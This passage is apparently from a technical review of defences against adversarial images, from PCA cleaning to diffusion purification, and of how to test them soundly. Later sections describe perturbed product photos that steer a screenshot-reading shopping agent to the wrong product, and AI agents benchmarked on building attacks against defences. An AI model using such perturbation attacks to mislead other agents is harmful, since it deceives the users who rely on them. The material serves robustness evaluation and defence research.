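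| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original authors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

All four rows use an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The papers that proposed the first and third defences tested them against attacks that used knowledge of how they worked, but those attacks were too weak. PixelDefend dismissed an attack through the whole system because it would take too much computation and its gradients would vanish, but BPDA avoided both problems.

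The last row shows that a cleaning or encoding step can also make a good defence worse. Adversarial training alone kept about 47% accuracy at this budget. Adding thermometer encoding lowered that accuracy because the network was then trained against a weak attack and did not learn to resist a strong one.

Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, is geometrically closer to PCA cleaning. It replaces the input with the nearest image that a generator network can produce, much as PCA replaces it with the nearest image in the retained subspace. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator could produce. A perfect projection would leave these unchanged, just as PCA leaves a perturbation in the retained subspace unchanged. But Defense-GAN's search for the nearest image is imprecise and altered these images, so Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.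 The remaining protection came from errors in the search, which a PCA projection does not make.

### Feature squeezing and combined defences

Feature squeezing removes detail from an image by rounding colours and by applying a median filter. It is mainly used to detect attacks. The system classifies the original and squeezed images and flags the input if their class probabilities differ too much. Against several versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, used by attackers unaware of the defence, a detector using only the median filter reached 98.8% detection accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. Xu, Evans and Qi, who proposed the method, warned in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) that this success did not rule out effective attacks.

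He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built attacks for the median filter, the rounding and the combined detector. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried with the settings below. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding colours (to 1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
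| Median filter (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. It is a closer parallel to PCA than rounding is, because He and colleagues could include it in the network and compute gradients through it. Rounding appeared to help, raising the required perturbation 2.8-fold on MNIST and 4.4-fold on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figure for rounding is probably too high, since the combined detector, which includes rounding, needed a smaller perturbation than rounding alone. To pass the detector, an image has to receive similar class probabilities with and without rounding, so most images that pass should also fool a classifier that only rounds. He and colleagues' attack on rounding had no gradient to follow, so it optimised the perturbation on the network without rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded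 image happened to be misclassified. A better attack would presumably have found perturbations no larger than the detector's 0.601.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the feature-squeezing detector on both datasets by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion. The original tests of the detector had used perturbations that were too easy to undo, as had some of the PCA tests against minimal attacks.

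He and colleagues' results are also discouraging for defenders who want to use PCA as one layer among several. They combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average perturbation needed for a successful attack rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Part of the reason is that the detectors shared weaknesses. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

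### ME-Net

ME-Net is the closest relative of PCA cleaning among these defences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, start from the fact that an image, written as a matrix of pixel values, is usually close to low-rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of it. In most MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five such patterns hold 90% of the energy. The defence has three steps:

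1. Keep each pixel with probability $p$ and set the others to zero.
2. Rebuild the whole image as a low-rank matrix that fits the remaining pixels.
3. Classify the rebuilt image with a network trained on images rebuilt in the same way.

One version of the second step minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(\hat{M}_{ij} - X_{ij})^2 + \lambda\|\hat{M}\|_*,$$

where $X$ is the masked image, $\hat{M}$ the rebuilt one and $\Omega$ the set of pixels kept. The last term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its patterns, so it pushes weak patterns to zero. A simpler version computes the singular values of the masked image and discards the small ones. Without the random mask, that would be almost the same as single-image PCA on rows.

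Yang and colleagues reasoned that dropping pixels destroys the fine structure of the perturbation and that rebuilding the image restores its global structure. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained on ten random masks per image with $p$ between 0.8 and 1. At test time they set $p$ to the average of the training values, so the mask removed only about a tenth of the pixels.

All of their figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

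| Training | Attack | Without ME-Net | With ME-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD transferred from a separately trained copy, 40 steps | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary | Boundary attack, which sees only labels | 3.5% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary | 1,000 steps of PGD, using BPDA for ME-Net | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial | 1,000 steps of PGD, using BPDA for ME-Net | 45.0% | 52.8% |

ME-Net's 40.8% accuracy was unusually high for a cleaning step without adversarial training. In the same paper, total variation minimisation kept 0.4% accuracy under comparable attacks. ME-Net also seemed to improve clean accuracy, from 93.4% to 94.9% with ordinary training. One of the paper's comparisons lists a clean accuracy of 94.8% next to a white-box accuracy of 52.8%, but these appear to describe different networks. The 52.8% matches the adversarially trained network, whose clean accuracy was 85.5%.

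Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. The first preprocessed the image and then attacked the result with BPDA. The second projected each gradient onto the leading singular vectors of the original image, which is very close to the natural attack on PCA cleaning. Both attacks were less effective than plain BPDA, and the ordinarily trained network kept 41.5% accuracy under the first and 64.9% under the second.

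That should have raised doubts about the attacks, since knowledge of a defence should never make an attacker weaker. The projected attack probably did badly because ME-Net's retained subspace changes with the perturbation and with every random mask, so the original image's singular vectors are only a guess at what will survive. Restricting the perturbation to a few of those vectors also leaves the attacker very little freedom. With a fixed PCA step, by contrast, projecting the gradient is exactly right.

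The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* pointed out that BPDA alone doesn't account for ME-Net's randomness. It suggested combining BPDA with averaging over the random masks, a combination that had already defeated other preprocessing defences.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented all thirteen defences they attacked, which came from leading conferences and included ME-Net. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but it was often one that had broken an earlier defence and was reused without adjustment. For most of the thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model, which meant the defence added no robustness.

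They connect four of their general lessons with ME-Net. Attackers should include the preprocessing when they compute the attack, concentrate on the part of the defence that matters, and use a loss whose increase brings the attack closer to success. The fourth lesson is that adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in it. Many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net's apparent gain from 45.0% to 52.8% is therefore poor evidence that low-rank cleaning adds to adversarial training.

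Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether some version of these techniques could help. They object to the evidence that the techniques work, and the same objection applies to a low-rank PCA defence tested only with attacks not designed against it.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To purify an image $x$, the defender first adds random noise $\eta$:

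$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\eta.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced this method, DiffPure, in 2022.

The noise can be much larger than the perturbation. These models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The perturbation can still affect the classifier's output more than the noise does, because it is aligned with the classifier's weights and the noise isn't.

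Early results were strong, but Lee and Kim re-examined the method in 2023 with PGD attacks that average the gradient over many random draws, and found it less robust than its authors had reported. The figures still vary enormously with the attacker. These are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Purifier | Attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 10 BPDA steps, 10 random draws per step | 86.5% | 85.0% | Huang and colleagues |
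| DiffPure | 200 BPDA steps, 20 random draws per step | 92.5% | 42.2% | *PurSAMERE* |
| Diffusion purifier, random denoising | 20 BPDA steps, random numbers known | 85.9% | 16.8% | *PurSAMERE* |
| Diffusion purifier, deterministic denoising | 20 BPDA steps, random numbers known | 88.4% | 5.0% | *PurSAMERE* |

*PurSAMERE* takes the second row from Xiao Li and colleagues and the last two from Yiming Liu and colleagues, both published in 2025. The studies also used different classifiers, so the number of attack steps doesn't explain the whole difference between 85.0% and 42.2%.

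An attacker who knows the random numbers in advance is unrealistic if the defender draws new ones for every image. Athalye and colleagues, for example, give the attacker only the distribution of these numbers. The last two rows still suggest that much of the robustness comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the draw, not from the model's ability to recover the original picture. Yiming Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

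*Frequency-aware purification.* Huang and colleagues reported some of the highest accuracies with MANI-Pure, which they used to clean images before passing them to CLIP, a large image classifier that they left unchanged. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 94.1% without an attack, 91.0% under PGD, 92.2% under AutoAttack and 88.7% under BPDA. PGD and BPDA ran for only 10 steps and averaged over 10 random draws per step. AutoAttack ran in its standard version, which doesn't average over draws.

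The order of these figures is suspicious. AutoAttack should usually do more damage than 10 steps of PGD, and it did against all three adversarially trained networks in the same comparison, but it did less damage against five of the six purifiers. One purifier, DDPM++, lost only 0.2 percentage points under BPDA. The most likely explanation is that randomness still disrupted the attacks.

The method has two parts. The first is meant to add more noise at frequencies where the image is weak, on the theory that perturbations concentrate there. It turns frequency weights into a map $W$ over the pixels and multiplies random noise by $W$. But the noise in different pixels is independent, so $W$ changes where in the image the noise falls while its average spectrum stays flat, with energy proportional to $\sum_i W_i^2$ at every frequency.

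The second part, FreqPure, copies the strength of the low-frequency waves from the incoming image into the purified one and keeps their positions close to the original. This preserves the picture's content, but it probably also lets through much of a low-frequency perturbation, as PCA does. An attack confined to those frequencies would test this.

LoRID, a low-rank purification method presented at a 2025 conference, combines diffusion with tensor factorisation, which extends low-rank approximation to arrays with more than two dimensions. It applies several rounds of light noising and denoising instead of one heavy round. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks*, it outperformed other methods in every test, under both white-box and black-box attacks. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. It defines a white-box attacker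 as one who knows the AI model's architecture and parameters. This definition doesn't mention the purifier, so it would also cover an attacker unaware of the cleaning.

*Deterministic purification.* *PurSAMERE* removes the randomness altogether. It searches near the incoming image for one that a noise-removing model reconstructs with little error, and it always uses the same random numbers. The classifier also trains on purified images. How far the search may move the image strongly affects the result:

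| Largest L2 change by the purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 BPDA steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

This attacker knew the purifier and its random numbers, yet accuracy was still 67.9% with 200 attack steps on 1,000 images. This result is more convincing than the 84.2% accuracy the same system had against an unaware attacker. However, the attack uses the identity as the purifier's gradient. This is a rough approximation because purification can move the image by up to 3, while an 8/255 perturbation measures at most 1.74. If the gradient points the wrong way, more attack steps won't correct it. A query attack, or one that computes gradients through the purifier's search, might lower the accuracy further.

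### Agents that read screenshots

Newer research tests input cleaning for vision-language models, which take both images and text. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, use diffusion to turn a perturbation into something like ordinary random noise, then train the model to tolerate such noise. They don't rely on diffusion to remove the perturbation completely. With random noise added to the image, this training cut the share of toxic responses from 44.1% to 16.5% for one model and from 60.1% to 42.3% for another. No attacker optimised that noise, so these figures don't measure robustness to adaptive attacks. The defence combines removal with desensitising, as PCA does when the defender retrains the classifier.

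Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, ran a direct comparison of unaware and adaptive attackers. Their agent, built on the model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product, by up to 64/255 per pixel value, to make the agent choose it. The unaware attacker knows the model and the task. The adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises the perturbation through it on the page in question. On 60 pages, the agent chose correctly this often:

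| Defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer diffusion | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that the model attends to. It lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3 percentage points, the same as JPEG, so its advantage over JPEG doesn't come from losing more accuracy on those pages. The version with more noise lowered accuracy by 5.3 points.

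Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive figures for diffusion as upper bounds because the attack had to follow gradients through the denoiser and new random noise at each of its 60 steps, and it averaged only two draws per step. The 57.5% figure also has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 70%, because the test used so few pages.

An attacker can weaken a defence without knowing its exact settings. In a separate test, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, which the defence compressed with JPEG at quality 20. The attackers had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 70.6% when they had prepared only for qualities of 60 to 95, and fell to 58.5% when they added a perturbation prepared for qualities of 10 to 95.

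In the web-shop test, Divide-and-Conquer purification left a median of 91% of the energy of smooth, low-frequency perturbations in the product photo. The agent still usually chose correctly when the attacker was unaware of the defence, so purification apparently disrupted the pattern enough to spoil its effect on the model without removing most of it.

### How far the record applies to PCA

Most of these defences were vulnerable because their output resembles their input, so a change to the input usually produces a similar change in the output. PCA cleaning shares this property. With JPEG or quilting, an attacker has to approximate how the output changes with the input, but with PCA the attacker can compute it exactly.

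Yet many of the worst failures happened because the original tests had missed adversarial examples that were there all along. PCA doesn't hide its gradients, so a better attack is likely to change results less if they were already measured with the exact gradient. Bhagoji and colleagues measured their sixfold gain for a support vector machine with the optimal attack, so it will not disappear as the 60% for image transformations did. The failures of other defences give the most reason to doubt PCA results that relied on rough gradients or on attackers unaware of the defence. For convolutional networks, Carlini and Wagner's direct test of PCA is better evidence than any analogy with other defences.

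The accuracy that diffusion purifiers keep against adaptive attackers is no reason to expect the same from PCA. Diffusion purifiers draw new noise for every image, so an attacker needs a perturbation that works for most draws. They are also non-linear and have learned what pictures look like, so they can treat a smooth shadow differently on a face and on a wall. In principle, they could remove a broad, low-frequency pattern that doesn't fit the picture. PCA removes the same part of a given perturbation whatever the picture shows, and it keeps any such pattern that lies in the retained subspace.

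## What a sound test of PCA cleaning includes

Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knows about their PCA defence could get past it, but they didn't build such an attack. The suspicion is reasonable, but without a success rate or a budget, it doesn't show that the defence is broken. Their recovery rates don't show that an informed attacker would fail, either.

To show that the PCA detector can be bypassed, someone has to run the attack. An attacker would need images that the detector accepts as ordinary, or flagged images for which the system's substitute label is also wrong. An earlier attack on a similar detector suggests that this is feasible. That detector flagged images whose class scores shifted too much under random noise, and it was originally reported to catch 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave an image either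 unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusual confidence. They instead adjusted each image until the network's raw scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their images. The same method would be a natural first attempt against the PCA detector, which also relies on confidence, but it is untested there.

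### What non-adaptive results can support

Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy with PCA cleaning against an attacker who ignores the cleaning. A reader can infer that most of those perturbations lose their effect. An informed attacker with the same budget could submit the same images, so accuracy against that attacker is at most 80% and could be as low as zero.

Two methods related to PCA cleaning ended up near the bottom of that range. One keeps only the largest $k$ wave coefficients of an MNIST digit, rebuilds the digit and classifies it with a network trained on such images. The original evaluation used only attacks on the base classifier and reported over 75% accuracy when the attacker could change 55 pixels. That accuracy was implausible, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues put the cleaning step in front of the network,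 computed gradients through both and ran an existing attack. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

The other, a 2021 defence by Chen and colleagues, uses PCA inside the network to move each layer's output closer to the leading components. Chen and colleagues argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 under the unaware attack. An approximate gradient through the correction lowered this to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD to 5.6%.

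### The order of the tests

Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn researchers not to follow it blindly. For PCA cleaning, a sensible order is:

| Step | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the threat model | A defence that stops one kind of attacker stops them all |
| 2. Train the same architecture without PCA, and a strong undefended one | The projection deserves the credit for the system's robustness |
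| 3. Attack the whole system with exact gradients | Cleaning has removed the danger, when the attack was aimed at a different system |
| 4. Check the gradients against finite differences | The defence works, when the attack code has a bug |
| 5. Vary $k$, steps, restarts and budget | One favourable setting represents the defence |
| 6. Add a gradient-free attack | No adversarial image exists because gradients didn't lead to one |
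| 7. Report clean accuracy | A classifier that has become less useful has become more secure |
| 8. Use more than MNIST | A benefit that comes from centred digits on a blank background holds for photographs |

*Threat model.* The threat model defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits. For PCA cleaning, it specifies whether any wrong label counts as a success, whether the attacker has the components, the mean image and $k$, and which norm and budget apply. Critics have to keep to it too. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L∞ attack doesn't refute a claim about L2. The claimed robustness also has to be possible. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so nobody can credibly claim robustness beyond that.

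*Baselines.* Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network during classification. Four of their results, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, show why the undefended network belongs in the table:

| Defence | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
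| Purification with a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification guided by a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Added layer designed for stability | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

The defence with 52.2% slightly weakened a network that had already been trained to resist attacks, even though it looks the best of the four. A test of PCA also needs a strong baseline, because in Carlini and Wagner's test an ordinary convolutional network was more robust than the fully connected one that PCA protected.

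A sound test also checks whether a gain in robustness comes from the projection removing part of the perturbation or from training making the network less sensitive to it. The tester trains a network on cleaned images, then attacks it with and without the projection, computing a new attack each time. If the network is equally robust both times, the gain came from training. If it is weaker without the projection, the projection was blocking directions to which the network is still sensitive.

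Even with exact gradients through the projection, a poor choice of loss can make the attack fail. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network whose largest class score was near 0 and whose other scores were near −200, which makes the usual loss hard to optimise. They replaced it with a loss that directly measured the distance to each class's target, and the network's accuracy fell to under 0.5%. Repeating the attack with a second loss, based on the gap between raw scores, helps guard against this problem and takes little extra work.

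A tester can check the gradient independently of the code that computes it by using finite differences, as query attacks do, measuring the loss a small step $h$ forwards and backwards along a component. The measured slope should match the computed one along a retained component and be zero along a discarded one. If the slope along a discarded component isn't zero, the classifier is still receiving something that the cleaning was supposed to remove.

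Repeating the check with $h$ about as large as an attack step is worthwhile, because a gradient can be correct only over distances too small to guide the attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network that kept only the strongest responses in each layer. Its output jumped after tiny changes to the image, so its gradients were correct only within a tiny region. At each of 100 attack steps, they averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The original paper had claimed 13.1% and 50.0% respectively.

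The values of $k$ tested should include $d$, the full number of components. At $k = d$ the projection leaves each image unchanged, so the attack should do as much damage as it does to the undefended network. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Each value of $k$ needs its own attack, and the defender should choose $k$ using different images from those used for the final result.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't improve. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. They also recommend at least ten random starting points, and Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack often lowers accuracy by 10% or more. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attempt fails. Two attacks might each leave 40% of the images correct, but if only half of those images are the same,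 the robust accuracy is 20%. Lin and colleagues scored their shopping agent this way. They attacked each page with a pixel perturbation, a low-frequency one and one made without knowledge of the defence, and counted the worst result. The same combination would work well for testing PCA cleaning, since low-frequency perturbations largely survive it.

A sound test includes attacks that don't use gradients. These attacks need only the system's outputs, so misleading gradients can't stop them from finding adversarial images. One of the defences that Croce and colleagues tested nudges every image towards the label the network already rates most likely. This raises the network's confidence and disrupts attacks that rely on it. The defence's reported accuracy was 79.2%. An attack that used only labels, with 10,000 queries per image, reduced this to 66.6%, the same figure as for the network without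 the defence.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. One is the gradient-free Square Attack, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the others as two self-tuning versions of PGD and an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Croce and colleagues warn that AutoAttack isn't designed for defences that run an optimisation during classification, and RobustBench also excludes randomised defences and those with zero gradients. A fixed PCA step has none of these properties, so AutoAttack is a fair test of it if the projection is part of the attacked model. Diffusion purifiers need more than AutoAttack, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 random draws per step.

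Transferred attacks are a useful addition to the test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that perturbations made to survive one diffusion purifier also fooled classifiers protected by others. For PCA, the tester could transfer attacks between systems with different values of $k$. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

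A sound test reports accuracy on clean images. If a classifier labels every image a frog, no attack can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%. PCA with a very small $k$ moves towards this extreme because different images start to look alike. Papers that report only attack success among correctly classified images leave out this loss of accuracy. Tests of a detector should also report its false alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the share of attacks it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images.

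*Data.* Carlini and Wagner found that most defences that helped on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10. One detector used the network's last hidden layer to score how typical an image was. On MNIST, evading it raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, one of the largest increases they saw. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, since 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. A test of PCA cleaning therefore needs photographs and a convolutional network.

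### Signs of a weak attack

With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker can submit a picture of something else. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet a defence that combined many networks reported nearly 40% accuracy at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The paper proposing it cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite and found a numerically unstable calculation in the code. They removed it, aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn and restarted each attack five times. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy dropped from the reported 57% to under 5%.

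An iterative attack should also beat a one-step attack, since it can take the same step and then continue. In the original tests of the self-supervised purifier, FGSM often did more damage than PGD, which should have prompted a search for a better iterative attack. Croce and colleagues ran one for 1,000 steps, averaging gradients over the purifier's intermediate images, which gave the 3.7% in their results.

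Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attack weaker either. A test is suspect if a gradient-free attack beats one with full access, or if an attack designed for the defence does worse than a generic one, as happened with ME-Net. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the images on which only the weaker attack succeeds. Implausibly good results are also suspect. One ensemble reported 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02, above the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network, but the main attacks in its original evaluation ran for only ten steps.

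Attack software can make a defence look stronger than it is. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial one. If a tester runs it on a robust network and transfers the results to a defended version, most of the "attacked" images are therefore clean. For this reason, the stability layer's accuracy was 60.9% on images from AutoAttack but only 52.2% on images from PGD, which was set to return the altered image even when the attack failed.

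A fixed PCA step gives the attacker exact gradients, so any of these signs in a PCA experiment probably means there is a mistake in the attack. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that the attack was sound. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the paper on the noise-based detector, partly because it reported little besides detection rates, and they still evaded the detector completely.

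### Attacks built by AI agents

Few researchers re-test other people's defences, so it matters whether software can do it. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), a year after Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their program searched combinations of known building blocks for an attack on each of 24 defences. For ten models, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the rest it did about as well or slightly better.

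Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave the whole task to language models. An agent receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of them. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 tidy ones from a self-study course. An attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half of the clean figure. The agent works in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real code, got this far:

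| Stage | Real defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 11 |

Most failures were engineering problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent made one up using the sum of the input pixels, which didn't help it find an attack. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

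In the conference version, which followed in July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the tidy ones. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that every test of a defence should include such an automated attack.

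A fixed PCA step should be easy for an agent to handle at the first two stages, where the best 2025 agent failed on 29 of the 51 defences. An agent could probably build the basic adaptive attack for a few dollars, so authors have little reason to publish only non-adaptive results. But an agent's failure is weak evidence of robustness, because the 2025 agents also failed on most of the real defences, and researchers have shown that more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples don't work.
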